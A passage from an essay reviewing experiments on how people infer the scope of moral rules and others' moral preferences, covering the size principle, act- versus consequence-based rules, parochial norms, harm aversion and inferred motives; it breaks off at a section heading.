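A boy at a riding school opens a gate, leaves it open and hears an instructor say, "That's against the rule!" He now knows that he broke a rule, but not what else it covers or whom it applies to. It may only forbid pupils to leave open a gate they have opened, or it may also require them to shut any open gate they pass. It may apply to everybody at the school or only to beginners.

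Researchers study this kind of inference by inventing a rule, showing people a few violations of it and asking about new cases. Much of the work comes from the philosopher Shaun Nichols and his collaborators, who argue that people infer the scope of a rule much as children infer the meaning of a word.

### The size principle

If someone points at a Dalmatian and uses an unfamiliar word, the word could mean "Dalmatian" or "dog". *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word used this way. Those who heard it applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three used it only for Dalmatians. Both meanings fit all three animals, but three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered every dog.

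The *size principle* expresses this idea as a likelihood. If the examples are random draws from the cases that hypothesis h covers, the probability of n examples is

P(examples | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

as long as h covers all of them. If it fails to cover even one, the probability is zero. A narrow hypothesis spreads its probability over fewer cases, so each example that fits it counts for more, and the advantage multiplies with every further example.

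Suppose a child knows 100 dogs, of which 5 are Dalmatians. At first she thinks a new word is 100 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", because most words she hears name common kinds of thing. Hearing the word used for one Dalmatian favours the narrow meaning by 100/5, or 20 to 1, so "dog" is still ahead by 5 to 1. Hearing it used for three Dalmatians favours the narrow meaning by 20³, or 8,000 to 1, which puts "Dalmatian" ahead by 80 to 1. She generalises broadly from one example because of her prior, which the size principle outweighs after three.

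May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks one of several dice, each with 6 to 10 sides, and rolls a number below 6 twelve times in a row. Any of the dice could produce this result, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

Lopez explains that the inference assumes learners expect the examples to be random and representative. If the child's aunt breeds Dalmatians and is pointing at her own dogs, she would have pointed at three Dalmatians whatever the word meant, so the child should draw no conclusion from their all being the same breed.

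### Causing an outcome and allowing it

Many everyday rules forbid people to do something but don't require them to prevent it. Someone can accept that she should keep her promises without thinking that she should minimise the number of promises other people break. Nichols and his collaborators call a rule *act-based* if it forbids producing an outcome, and *consequence-based* if it also forbids letting the outcome happen or persist. The boy at the riding school has to decide which kind of rule he has broken.

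Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle explains why people usually settle on the act-based version. Every violation of the act-based gate rule also violates the consequence-based one, but not vice versa, so the act-based rule is the smaller hypothesis. If all the example violations are acts, a rational learner should increasingly favour it. This explanation competes with two older ones, one attributing such distinctions to emotion and the other to an innate moral grammar.

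In the experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on the paper, when the examples all showed somebody doing something that caused an outcome, participants applied the rule to other actions and outcomes of the same form. They did not apply it to people who had merely failed to prevent the outcome. Participants learned that the rule covered omissions only when the examples included omissions.

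A learner who follows the size principle would respond in this way, but so would one who already expects rules to be act-based. A further result suggests that people do have this expectation. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that in the 2016 experiments, a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule. Under the size principle, one example is only weak evidence for such a rule. If pupils open gates and walk past open gates equally often, the consequence-based rule covers twice as many cases as the act-based one. One scolding for opening a gate then favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, giving it a probability of 0.67 if the two rules were equally likely beforehand. Three scoldings would raise that to 0.89.

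These figures also depend on how the learner counts omissions. If pupils walk past an open gate nine times for each time one of them opens it, a single example favours the act-based rule by 10 to 1. If everybody who could have shut the gate that afternoon counts as a separate violation, the ratio is much larger. The size principle does not specify how to count omissions, so a modeller can make one example look like weak or overwhelming evidence.

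The assumption of random sampling is doubtful here as well. An instructor can see who opened a gate more easily than who neglected to shut it, so she may scold only the openers even if the rule covers both. Lopez describes a child who is scolded more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share his own. She suggests that surprisingly few such observations, spread over a few types of situation, might teach him a general distinction between acts and omissions. That seems plausible, but the child is scolded for both, so he learns that taking is worse, whereas the size principle only helps to infer which acts a rule covers.

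The blog post objects instead that learning a rule falls short of understanding it. Its author accepts that a narrow reading makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws, but thinks moral rules should hold up when someone asks what they are for. The gate rule is presumably meant to keep the horses in, and an open gate lets them out whoever opened it. A learner who asked about the rule's purpose would therefore extend it to omissions without seeing any examples of them. The post applies the same reasoning to laws that gave only men the vote or the right to own property, since it is hard to think of a purpose for such rights that applies to men but not to women. A purely statistical learner who grew up under those laws would have reproduced them unchanged.

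### A learned expectation about rules

Ayars and Nichols propose that when people expect a new rule to be act-based before they have seen much evidence, they are relying on an overhypothesis, like the belief that every bag in a stack holds marbles of one colour. Most of the rules people learn are act-based, so they come to expect the next one to be act-based too. The expectation could instead be innate, but if it is learned, teaching people other kinds of rules should change it. Three studies tested this prediction.

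In the first study, one group of participants learned three consequence-based rules and another learned three act-based rules. Both groups then learned a new rule, and participants who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it also prohibited allowing an outcome.

Participants in the second study saw either one or three consequence-based rules, and those who saw three were more likely to expect another. Both groups had encountered the idea of a rule against allowing something, so the difference must come from the number of such rules rather than merely from having the idea in mind.

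The third study used a less obvious manipulation. Some participants saw examples of ordinary act-based laws, while others saw examples of strict-liability laws, under which a person is guilty even if the harm was an accident. Both groups then learned a new rule. Those who had seen the strict-liability laws were more likely to think that the new rule also covered accidents.

These experiments come closer than most to testing generalisation to a new kind of situation, although the task stayed the same throughout. A participant who had stored only verdicts about the first three rules would have had no reason to read the new fourth rule differently, so participants must have carried over something more abstract.

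They provide less certain evidence about the origin of the bias. All three show that the bias responds to evidence, but an innate bias could do that too. The speed of the change is also a slight problem for the proposal, because adults already have years of experience with rules. Suppose someone has learned 100 rules, 90 of them act-based, and gives each the same influence. Three more consequence-based rules should raise her expectation that the next will be consequence-based only from 10% to about 13%. If the change was much bigger, participants probably treated the experimenter's rules as a separate family, as they might treat a new stack of bags. A sensible learner could well do this, but then the experiment shows how people learn about one family of rules and only suggests how they acquired the general bias in childhood.

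According to May, Nichols thinks most rules are act-based because such rules are easy to follow and enforce, and so serve human purposes well. May points out that a nativist could say the same about the evolutionary past, when groups with act-based rules might have cooperated better and outcompeted others.

### Whom a rule binds

Rules also differ in whom they apply to. Only cashiers may take money from the till, and only construction workers may operate a jackhammer. A *parochial* norm applies only to some groups, while an *inclusive* norm applies to everyone. Children are rarely told whom a rule covers, so they have to infer it from a few cases.

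One explanation is that people are tribal by nature, so merely thinking of people as a group leads a child to treat what the group's members do as a rule for them. Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about two invented groups, for example that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people instead weigh the evidence. The size principle, unlike a tribal bias, predicts that the learner's inference will depend on the size of the group the violators belong to. If all the known violators belong to a small minority, the learner should suspect that the rule applies only to that minority. If they all belong to a large majority, this would be unsurprising even under a rule that covered everyone,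 so the rule may well do so.

The researchers recruited 480 adults online and showed them an island with about 100 inhabitants. The inhabitants were Hibbles and Glerks, except in one condition that had only one group. All the violations came from one target group, which made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the population. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from the target group, each with the words "This is against the rule." Participants then judged other individuals, including another ribbon-wearer from the target group, a ribbon-wearer from a group that the video had not picked out, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg who had put on a ribbon. They then repeated the task with hats instead of ribbons.

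The table covers the trials in which participants applied the rule to the other ribbon-wearer from the target group and gave an interpretable pattern of answers. It excludes the remaining 12% of trials.

| Target group's share of the island | Rule applied to the target group only | Also to either the other group or the visitor | To all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% | 37% |
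| 80% | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| 100% | 19% | 10% | 71% |

The results go in the predicted direction, as do the rules participants wrote in their own words. The share who wrote an inclusive rule, such as "No hats allowed", was 30% when the target group made up 20% of the island, 33% when it made up half, 50% when it made up 80%, and 78% when there was only one group.

The largest change is in the last row, where participants had seen no second group and had little reason to think about groups. Among the islands with two groups, the share of parochial patterns falls by only 11 points, and hardly at all between 50% and 80%. The paper gives p = .002 for the difference between the 20% and 50% conditions, but the printed estimate and standard error imply about .02. Each person contributed two trials, and the regression as described does not account for this, so the evidence for the smaller differences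 is weaker than it appears.

Even so, a change in group size should not affect a learner who judged each new ribbon-wearer only by its resemblance to the four examples, because a Hibble is no more like a Glerk when Glerks are common. On the islands with two groups, participants applied the rule to the visiting Zorg more often than to the group whose ribbon-wearing had drawn no objection in the video (0.42 versus 0.28 in the 20% condition). This may be because the lack of objection suggested that the group was allowed to wear ribbons, whereas participants had no such evidence about Zorgs.

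Group size could also have mattered because a group that makes up four fifths of an island may seem to represent the whole island, so that "the Glerks may not wear ribbons" and "nobody here may wear ribbons" sound like the same rule. A researcher could separate this explanation from the size principle by varying the number of examples, which was always four in this study, as well as the size of the group. The size principle predicts that the effect of group size grows with each example.

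#### Children

The second study tested 120 children by video call, 30 at each age from 5 to 8. They saw either the 20% or the 80% island. The researchers could not score 22% of the trials because the child did not apply the rule to the other ribbon-wearer from the target group.

| | Ages 5–6, 20% island | Ages 5–6, 80% island | Ages 7–8, 20% island | Ages 7–8, 80% island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target group only | 4 of 47 | 7 of 45 | 17 of 51 | 8 of 45 |
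| One other individual too | 14 of 47 | 12 of 45 | 22 of 51 | 12 of 45 |
| All three | 29 of 47 | 26 of 45 | 12 of 51 | 25 of 45 |

The older children behaved roughly like the adults. A third of their trials were parochial on the 20% island, compared with 18% on the 80% island. The younger children mostly applied the rule to everybody, whatever the size of the group.

The evidence for an age difference is moderate. The difference is clear in the scores for whole trials (p = .01). In the analysis of separate judgments, the effect of group size changed significantly with age for the visitor (p = .046). For the group that the video had passed over, which is the one the theory is about, the change was not significant (p = .075).

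When children put the rule into words, 45% of the interpretable answers were parochial on the 20% island and 31% on the 80% island. Partington and colleagues take this to mean that even the younger children noticed the evidence. But the test they report combines all ages, and older children gave parochial rules more often, so the 5- and 6-year-olds may have contributed little to the difference.

This is surprising because children as young as three and a half use the same kind of evidence to infer what somebody likes. A child who sees a person pick only blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles will infer that the person prefers blue flowers. The researchers suggest that children see preferences as specific to each person but expect people to share norms.

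### How far people depart from the calculation

An ideal learner would favour the parochial rule much more strongly on the 20% island than on the 80% island. On the 20% island, 7 ribbon-wearers belong to the target group and 28 do not, so the parochial rule covers 7 individuals and the inclusive rule covers all 35. If the four examples are random draws with replacement, they favour the parochial rule by (35/7)⁴, or 625 to 1. On the 80% island, where 28 of the 35 belong to the target group, they favour it by (35/28)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. If both rules are equally probable beforehand, the probability of the parochial rule becomes 0.998 on the 20% island and 0.71 on the 80% island.

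This arithmetic assumes random sampling with replacement, but the video picked out four different individuals. Drawing without replacement changes the odds to about 1,500 to 1 and 2.6 to 1, which makes no practical difference. Either way, the calculation gives far more confidence in the parochial rule than people showed, since only 54% of adult trials on the 20% island fitted a purely parochial rule.

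Partington and colleagues made the same comparison with a Bayesian model that had only these two hypotheses. They compared the model's probability that the rule is inclusive with how often people applied the rule to the group that the video had passed over. The last column below, calculated here from their figures, gives the prior probability of an inclusive rule that would make the model match the adults.

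| Target group's share | Model's prediction, even priors | Adults | Prior needed to match the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Children departed even further from the model, at 0.52 on the 20% island and 0.55 on the 80% island. On the 20% island, the 5- and 6-year-olds were at 0.66 and the 7- and 8-year-olds were at 0.38.

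The researchers conclude that people have a prior in favour of inclusive rules. They point out that some such prior has to exist, because the size principle always favours the smallest hypothesis that fits. Without one, the best explanation of four violations would be a rule that binds only those four individuals. (Children proposed something like this in 5% of the rules they put into words.) An inclusive prior therefore explains why people generalise beyond the examples, and why a learner who has seen violations from only one group might still conclude that the rule applies to everyone.

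But a single prior doesn't fit the adult data, as the last column shows. The two bottom rows both imply a prior of about 0.7. With that prior, the model predicts that adults on the 20% island would extend the rule to the other group 0.4% of the time, but they did so 28% of the time. People's judgments change much less with group size than the model's predictions do.

Participants may give the examples less weight. If the four examples together counted for only 0.6 times as much as one random draw, a learner with even priors would extend the rule at rates of 0.28, 0.40 and 0.47 on the three islands with two groups, very close to what adults did. That would make sense if participants suspected that whoever made the video had chosen a group first and then looked for violators in it, since four Glerks in a row would then be expected. This version predicts a rate of 0.50 for the island with one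 group, but the observed rate was 0.70, so participants may still have had an inclusive prior there.

Alternatively, the averages may combine two kinds of people. If 28% of adults took every rule to bind everybody and the rest followed the calculation with even priors, the four rates would be 0.28, 0.32, 0.49 and 0.64, which also fits fairly well. Some of the 5- and 6-year-olds may likewise have just learned "no ribbons", without considering a rule for one group. This seems more natural than assuming they had a prior of 0.999, which the model would need to match their answers on the 20% island. Four averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a study that varied the number of examples, or told people how the researchers had chosen them, could probably do so.

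Partington and colleagues leave open where an inclusive prior would come from. It might be an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. That would be odd, because they also describe most rules as applying to only some people, and a learner who generalised from such rules would come to expect parochial ones. The age difference is consistent with children starting out inclusive and becoming less so as they learn about rules for cashiers and construction workers. But this account doesn't explain why children start out inclusive, and a study that tests each child only once cannot confirm it.

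The result contributes to the dispute about tribalism mainly by showing that people can acquire a parochial norm from evidence alone. In this setting, their bias was against parochial norms. Children may still have tribal biases, and adults may expose them to one-sided evidence. The researchers also note that they used labelled violations, whereas Roberts and colleagues used general statements about groups, and that the rules in their own study were about clothing and had no moral content. Earlier work suggests that children treat moral norms as more inclusive than conventions.

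### Are real moral rules too rich to learn this way?

Nativists have a more general objection. Mikhail (2011), in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, holds that normal people have a "moral grammar", a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles. His evidence includes the trolley problem. Most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but that he may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. These verdicts fit the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than causing equal harm as a side effect of doing good.

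Judging in this way is much more complex than applying a ban on ribbons. A person has to keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery. Few parents explain any of this to their children, and Mikhail thinks it implausible that children learn it from examples. People also recognise duties to rescue and prohibitions on unreasonable risk. To apply the second, they have to consider how likely the harm was, what else the person could have done and how burdensome that would have been.

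Nichols (2021) replied in his book *Rational Rules*. He accepts that moral rules are complex but argues that general-purpose statistical learning can explain how people acquire key features of them. According to May, Nichols argues that the stimulus is not poor, because children have plenty of data from which to infer the basic rules and their characteristic features. Two of his examples are learning that a rule covers only acts and learning to expect the same of new rules.

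He treats double effect in the same way. The harms that people cause intentionally are a subset of the harms they foresee. A child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make the classmate cry. If adults object only to cases like the first, the size principle favours a rule that forbids only intended harm.

People assume that an action is permitted if no rule forbids it. Mikhail builds a principle of this kind into his moral grammar, but Nichols argues that people could learn it from the way others teach. A helpful teacher chooses her examples so that the pupil can work out the rest. If she lists only what is forbidden, the pupil can infer that everything else is allowed.

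Nichols's book also covers whether a rule holds everywhere or only relative to some group. He compares this to a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. The best explanation is that July falls in winter in one hemisphere and summer in the other. He argues that people likewise treat disagreement about marrying cousins as a sign that the rule is relative, and consensus about stealing as a sign that the rule against it is universal. This is an account of how people classify rules, and widespread agreement could still be mistaken.

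The reply is strongest where the competing hypotheses are nested and easy to state. It is weaker for double effect, the principle that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Parents do scold children for careless side effects, and a single such scolding gives the narrow rule, which covers only harm as a means, a likelihood of zero. The child must then conclude that the rule covers both, but she can't infer from the size principle that one is worse than the other. She would need to learn a degree of wrongness for each, which is closer to learning weights.

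Statistical learning also requires some initial concepts. The learner in these models can already distinguish an intention from a foreseen effect, and causing something from failing to prevent it. The size principle helps the learner choose between hypotheses but doesn't supply the concepts in them. An empiricist can answer that children need these concepts anyway to understand what other people are doing. Lopez argues roughly this, allowing that children may have innate social and normative capacities but denying that these must include an innate moral theory. The disagreement with nativists is therefore narrower than it first appears, since both sides accept many innate capacities and differ over whether any of them are specific to morality.

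May, who is sympathetic to the book, also argues that a theory of moral learning must explain broad rules as fully as narrow ones, because many ordinary wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can reply that people learn broad rules when they see broad evidence. May's second point is that rules have exceptions, which parents rarely spell out. May thinks people learn to excuse white lies partly from experience, because nobody punishes such lies and being told one doesn't hurt much.

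His second point is about change in adulthood. American attitudes to gay people shifted within a few decades across age groups and religious denominations, and May doubts that some authority had announced a wider rule. He thinks a more important cause was that people found out that a child, friend or colleague they loved was gay, and then had to make their principles consistent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' internal alignment describes a similar process, which involves no inference about the scope of a rule.

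Nichols and his collaborators have shown that people can infer certain boundaries of a rule from sparse examples and transfer an expectation from one rule to the next. Nobody in these experiments learned anything as complex as the prohibition on unreasonable risk. The experiments also do not test the nativist's claim that children could not learn such a rule from examples, since doing so would require a record of what children hear.

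### Being bound by a rule and being protected by it

The scope of a rule is separate from the weights in a moral theory. A participant can decide that the ribbon rule binds Hibbles as well as Glerks without deciding how serious it is to wear a ribbon, whether a good enough reason would excuse it, or how much anyone cares about Hibbles. Two people could agree on the scope of a rule against lying and still disagree about whether to lie to protect a friend.

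Partington and colleagues begin their paper with an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti, a people of the Congo forest, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. This rule binds the Mbuti but protects only Mbuti property. The experiment instead varied whom a rule bound. A Hibble who put on a ribbon harmed nobody, so the rule had no victims whose interests could count for more or less. The researchers caution that their findings may not extend to norms that involve both someone who acts and someone who is affected.

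## Experiments on inferring how much one person values another

To study inferences about how much one person values another, experimenters show participants someone choosing between options that affect both the chooser and another person, then ask what the chooser will do next. Participants who predict well have probably estimated something like the weight the chooser gives to each person's welfare. Research on children started with the easier problem of working out what someone likes when nobody's welfare is at stake.

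### Children's inferences about likes and dislikes

Tamar Kushnir and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that took five red discs out of a box of toys. The box held only red discs for one group of children, 50% red discs for a second group, and 18% for a third. The experimenter then put a disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child, asked which one the squirrel liked, and repeated the procedure with different toys. Over the two rounds, children picked the kind of toy the squirrel had taken an average of 0.96 times when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when that kind made up half the toys, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%.

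Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) reproduce this pattern in *The Child as Econometrician* with a model that economists use to predict which cars or telephone services people will choose. In the model, an object's value to someone is the sum of the values of its features, and choices follow the same noisy rule as in the model of weighted principles. A squirrel with no preference would take five discs in a row once in 32 attempts from the evenly mixed box, but only about once in 5,300 from the box where discs are rare. Five discs from the second box are therefore much stronger evidence that the squirrel likes discs. Five discs from a box containing only discs are no evidence of a preference.

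Children also infer how strong a preference is. In a then-unpublished experiment reported by Lucas and colleagues, a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet took B more often than A and never chose between the two, but 86% of the preschoolers concluded that it liked A better. They must have relied on how consistent its choices were, as a learner also needs to do when estimating a weight.

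Christine Fawcett and Lori Markson found that two-year-olds who learned that an adult shared their taste in toys were more likely to rely on that adult's taste with a new toy than with a new food. The model predicts the same pattern if some features belong to only one category, because liking certain toys is then good evidence about other toys but poor evidence about food.

A child also has to discover that tastes differ. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik had an actor show delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, which most of the children preferred, and then ask the child for some food. Only one of eight 14-month-olds gave her broccoli, compared with 18 of 26 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues explain the change as a switch between two hypotheses. The first is that everyone has the same tastes. It explains a few choices well, because members of a family mostly like similar things,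 and Bayes' rule favours it because it is simpler. As the child sees more choices, small but regular differences accumulate until they are better explained by the second hypothesis, that each person has separate tastes. The simulation came closest to the children's behaviour when they gave the simpler hypothesis a prior of 0.9.

The first hypothesis pools everyone's choices and the second pools none, so a simulated child who has switched to the second predicts the actor's next choice only from the actor's earlier choice of broccoli. A hierarchical learner would also use what she knows about people's tastes in general. The toy and food experiments therefore support the view that children update their beliefs in a Bayesian way, and perhaps that they choose between two structures, but they do not show that children learn a group norm.

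Adults seem to reason in a similar way. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reports that Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) validated the same approach with adults in more complex settings. This is further evidence that people update their beliefs about one person's preferences, but it covers only the lower part of the hierarchy.

### Trading money against someone else's pain

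Molly Crockett's group studies choices in which the chooser can profit by hurting somebody. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe a task with two options, one of which brings the decider more money and an anonymous stranger more electric shocks. The value of this more harmful option to the decider is

V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the decider's *harm aversion*. The decider is indifferent when each extra shock brings κ / (1 − κ) units of money. Someone with a κ of 0.7 therefore demands about 2.3 units per shock, and someone with a κ of 0.3 demands about 0.4.

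Jenifer Siegel and colleagues turned this into a learning task. Participants predicted the choices of two agents and found out after each prediction whether they were right. The "good" agent demanded more than five times as much money per shock as the "bad" one. Every few trials, participants rated the agent's character from nasty to nice and said how certain they were. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* used the task with incarcerated men, who predicted 50 choices by each agent and rated the agent after every third prediction.

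An ideal learner could tell two such agents apart in far fewer than 50 choices. Suppose an agent can gain 6 more units of money if a stranger receives 4 more shocks. With β at 1, an agent whose κ is 0.3 takes the money with probability 0.95, and one whose κ is 0.7 takes it with probability 0.27. If the learner starts with even odds and the agent takes the money, her belief that κ is 0.3 rises to 0.78, and after three such choices it is 0.98. Finer distinctions require many more choices. She would need about 25 of this kind to distinguish a κ of 0.7 from one of 0.6 with odds of 20 to 1.

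Response times could speed up this inference, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers can infer social preferences from response times even without seeing the choices.

#### The learning model

Siegel and colleagues assume that participants hold a belief about the agent's κ, use it to predict the next choice, and correct it afterwards. Apart from a scaling factor, the correction has a simple form:

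new belief = old belief + uncertainty × prediction error

An observer therefore changes her mind much more after a surprise when she is uncertain than when she is confident. The standard alternative, the Rescorla–Wagner model, weights every prediction error equally. The Bayesian model fitted participants' predictions better, accounting for 87% of their variance in laboratory studies and 76% online.

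The researchers call their learning model a Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, but its levels describe how a belief changes over time, not individuals and groups. The model estimates one number for one agent. The victim is always an anonymous stranger, so an observer never has to separate concern for kin from concern for people in general. Each prediction is also about another trade of money for shocks, so the task tests generalisation to new cases of a familiar kind.

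#### Good and bad agents

Participants were less certain about the bad agent than about the good one, and they revised their beliefs about the bad agent more readily. In the earlier example of the villagers, the girl's uncertainty about a neighbour depends only on how many of his actions she has seen, so she would be as certain after fifty cruel choices as after fifty kind ones. A learner like her would not show the asymmetry seen in participants.

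The asymmetry seems specific to judgments of character. In a control experiment, participants predicted whether basketball players could score a given number of points and were equally uncertain about skilled and unskilled players.

Observers might think that bad people are more changeable. They might also react to bad behaviour as a threat, which makes their beliefs in general less certain and quicker to change. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* cites some evidence for the second explanation. In one of Siegel's studies, people who had watched bad behaviour also updated faster in a later, unrelated task about competence, which the first explanation alone would not predict. Yu and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry makes forgiveness easier, since people who have behaved badly can repair their reputations by behaving better.

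#### What harm aversion measures

A high κ does not necessarily mean that a person puts a high weight on a stranger's welfare. When deciders could also take shocks themselves for money, they demanded more on average to shock a stranger than to be shocked. If κ were a welfare weight, this would mean that people value strangers more than themselves, which is hard to reconcile with how most people spend their money.

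Brain imaging suggests a different explanation, that κ probably includes a dislike of profiting from harm. In people who were especially reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain, the dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in valuing rewards, responded less to money they would gain by shocking someone else. Brain responses to the stranger's pain did not predict this reluctance. Such a dislike is closer to the prohibitions in the appendix of the 2017 model than to the model's welfare weights.

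Someone who learns that a man will not shock a stranger for £10 cannot be sure that he would give £10 to a stranger in need. Predicting the man's donations would be a much harder test for participants than predicting another of his choices between money and shocks.

Beliefs about an agent's character affect moral judgments. In the two studies in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, participants judged how much blame or praise agents deserved for choices involving money and shocks. The amount of money and the number of shocks affected judgments of the bad agent more than judgments of the good one. Participants thus applied what they knew about the agent from one task to another, though both tasks involved the same kind of choice.

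### Generosity, envy and guilt

When a man divides ten sweets and gives four to a neighbour's child, he may care about the child or he may dislike having more than somebody else. With a fixed total, every sweet he gives away (up to an equal split) both helps the child and narrows the gap, so an observer cannot infer his motive from the division. Choices in which the total varies are more informative. If he prefers three sweets each to five for himself and four for the child, he must mind being ahead, provided he values both people's sweets.

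The Utility Bayesian Model in *Inferring Hidden Motives* represents these motives separately. In its simpler forms, the value of a division is

self-interest × own payoff + altruism × other's payoff − envy × shortfall − guilt × lead

The shortfall is how far the chooser is behind the other person, and the lead is how far he is ahead. Other parameters set how quickly sensitivity grows with the size of a payoff or gap, and how random the choices are. An observer starts with a normal prior over the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. The envy and guilt weights describe a simple form of fairness, a dislike of unequal payoffs, but do not cover the idea that someone has earned a larger share.

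#### Predicting programmed characters

In the first experiment, 83 students each made 160 predictions about four computer characters. One valued its own payoff and the other player's equally, one valued only its own, one wanted the other player to lose, and one wanted to lose. The students watched a character choose and then predicted its choice between different payoffs. The table shows how well several models accounted for these predictions, where lower scores are better.

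| Model of the observer | Score |
|---|---|
| Graded beliefs about self-interest and altruism (the Utility Bayesian Model) | 5,811 |
| Best of more than 15,000 models with a few fixed types of person | About 8,470 |
| Prior beliefs but no learning | 10,684 |
| Last choice only, with no memory | 12,058 |
| Chance | 13,272 |
| Good people and evil people | 14,640 |
| Altruistic, selfish and competitive people | 16,905 |
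| The four types that were actually in the experiment | 17,381 |

The printed score for chance looks wrong. By the paper's formula, a model that gives both options a probability of 0.5 should score 0.69 for each prediction, or about 9,200 in total. The printed figure would be correct if the researchers had used logarithms to base 2. If they used natural logarithms, the models without learning or memory did worse than guessing, and the best model with fixed types did only slightly better than guessing. The Utility Bayesian Model beats chance in both cases.

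The paper concludes that people place others on a continuous scale rather than sorting them into types. That may be right, but this kind of score heavily penalises confident mistakes, and a learner who considers only a few types soon becomes confident. The continuous model may therefore do better partly because it matches participants' hesitation. The comparison covered only self-interest and altruism, so it does not show that observers can infer envy or guilt.

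Observers' estimates should become more accurate with experience, and the paper's simulations show how quickly an ideal learner would improve. After 24 choices, simulated observers' beliefs about altruism correlated at 0.89 with the truth. Towards the end, the correlation was about 0.94 for the most consistent choosers and 0.82 for the most erratic ones.

#### Students playing each other

In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices. Each player's payoffs varied at random from one to five points, which separates motives that a fixed total would confound. The researchers compared 526 formulas for how people value a division of points. The best one had separate weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and three exponents.

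A second formula, which measures payoffs as gains or losses from the middle value of three points, fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the winning formula did. The improvement was small, since using the winning formula for everyone achieved 95% of the gain over chance that a separate formula for each student would have achieved. A learner who assumes that everyone chooses by the same formula would therefore make only modest errors in this game.

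### Expectations about someone new

Before seeing any of a stranger's choices, the student observers in *Inferring Hidden Motives* correctly expected self-interest to dominate. On average, choosers gave their own payoff about nine times the weight they gave the other person's. But the observers also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, whereas the choosers' decisions showed that they minded being ahead more.

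Such expectations resemble a group norm, but the model assumes that participants do not learn one during the experiment. It uses the same prior for every new counterpart, so a student who has just met three selfish players does not come to expect more selfishness from the fourth, as a hierarchical learner would.

People may also use themselves as a guide to others. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* studied non-moral preferences and found in simulations that starting from one's own tastes gives a small advantage on average, because most people hold majority tastes. The advantage should disappear for someone with unusual tastes, who would do better to start from the average person's tastes.

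*How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* comes closer to a hierarchical model, though it concerns patience and not morality. In its model, a person's own patience and someone else's both come from the same population, whose average the person does not know. Seeing how patient someone else is can therefore change her view of what she wants herself. Like the 2017 moral model, this model treats the spread of the population as known.

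*A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* describes a version of the harm-aversion task in which participants rate how nasty or nice they expect each agent to be before it has made any choices. This rating could help test whether people learn a group's norms. An experimenter could have people watch several members of a group, then rate a new member of that group and a member of another group. If people learn group norms, watching kind members should raise their expectations of the new member more than of the outsider.

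### Learning from how decisions turn out

People can also change how they make moral decisions without observing anyone else's choices. A woman who tells a white lie and loses a friend over it may decide to be more honest, even if everybody she knows tells such lies.

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025), 2,328 participants across four experiments faced a series of 13 realistic dilemmas. In each dilemma, a moral rule conflicted with the option that had the better expected consequences. In one, a man frozen with fear is blocking the ladder on a sinking ferry. If the participant pushes him off, he will probably die, but the people below can escape.

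After each decision, participants read what happened. In one condition, cost–benefit reasoning always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly, so pushing the man saved everyone else. In the other condition, the outcomes were reversed, so the man fell off by himself if the participant left him alone, but pushing him also brought down the ladder.

In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% when that strategy succeeded, and fell from 56% to 44% when following rules succeeded. The cost–benefit option sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing, so participants could not have produced this pattern just by learning to act more often.

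#### Strategies or actions

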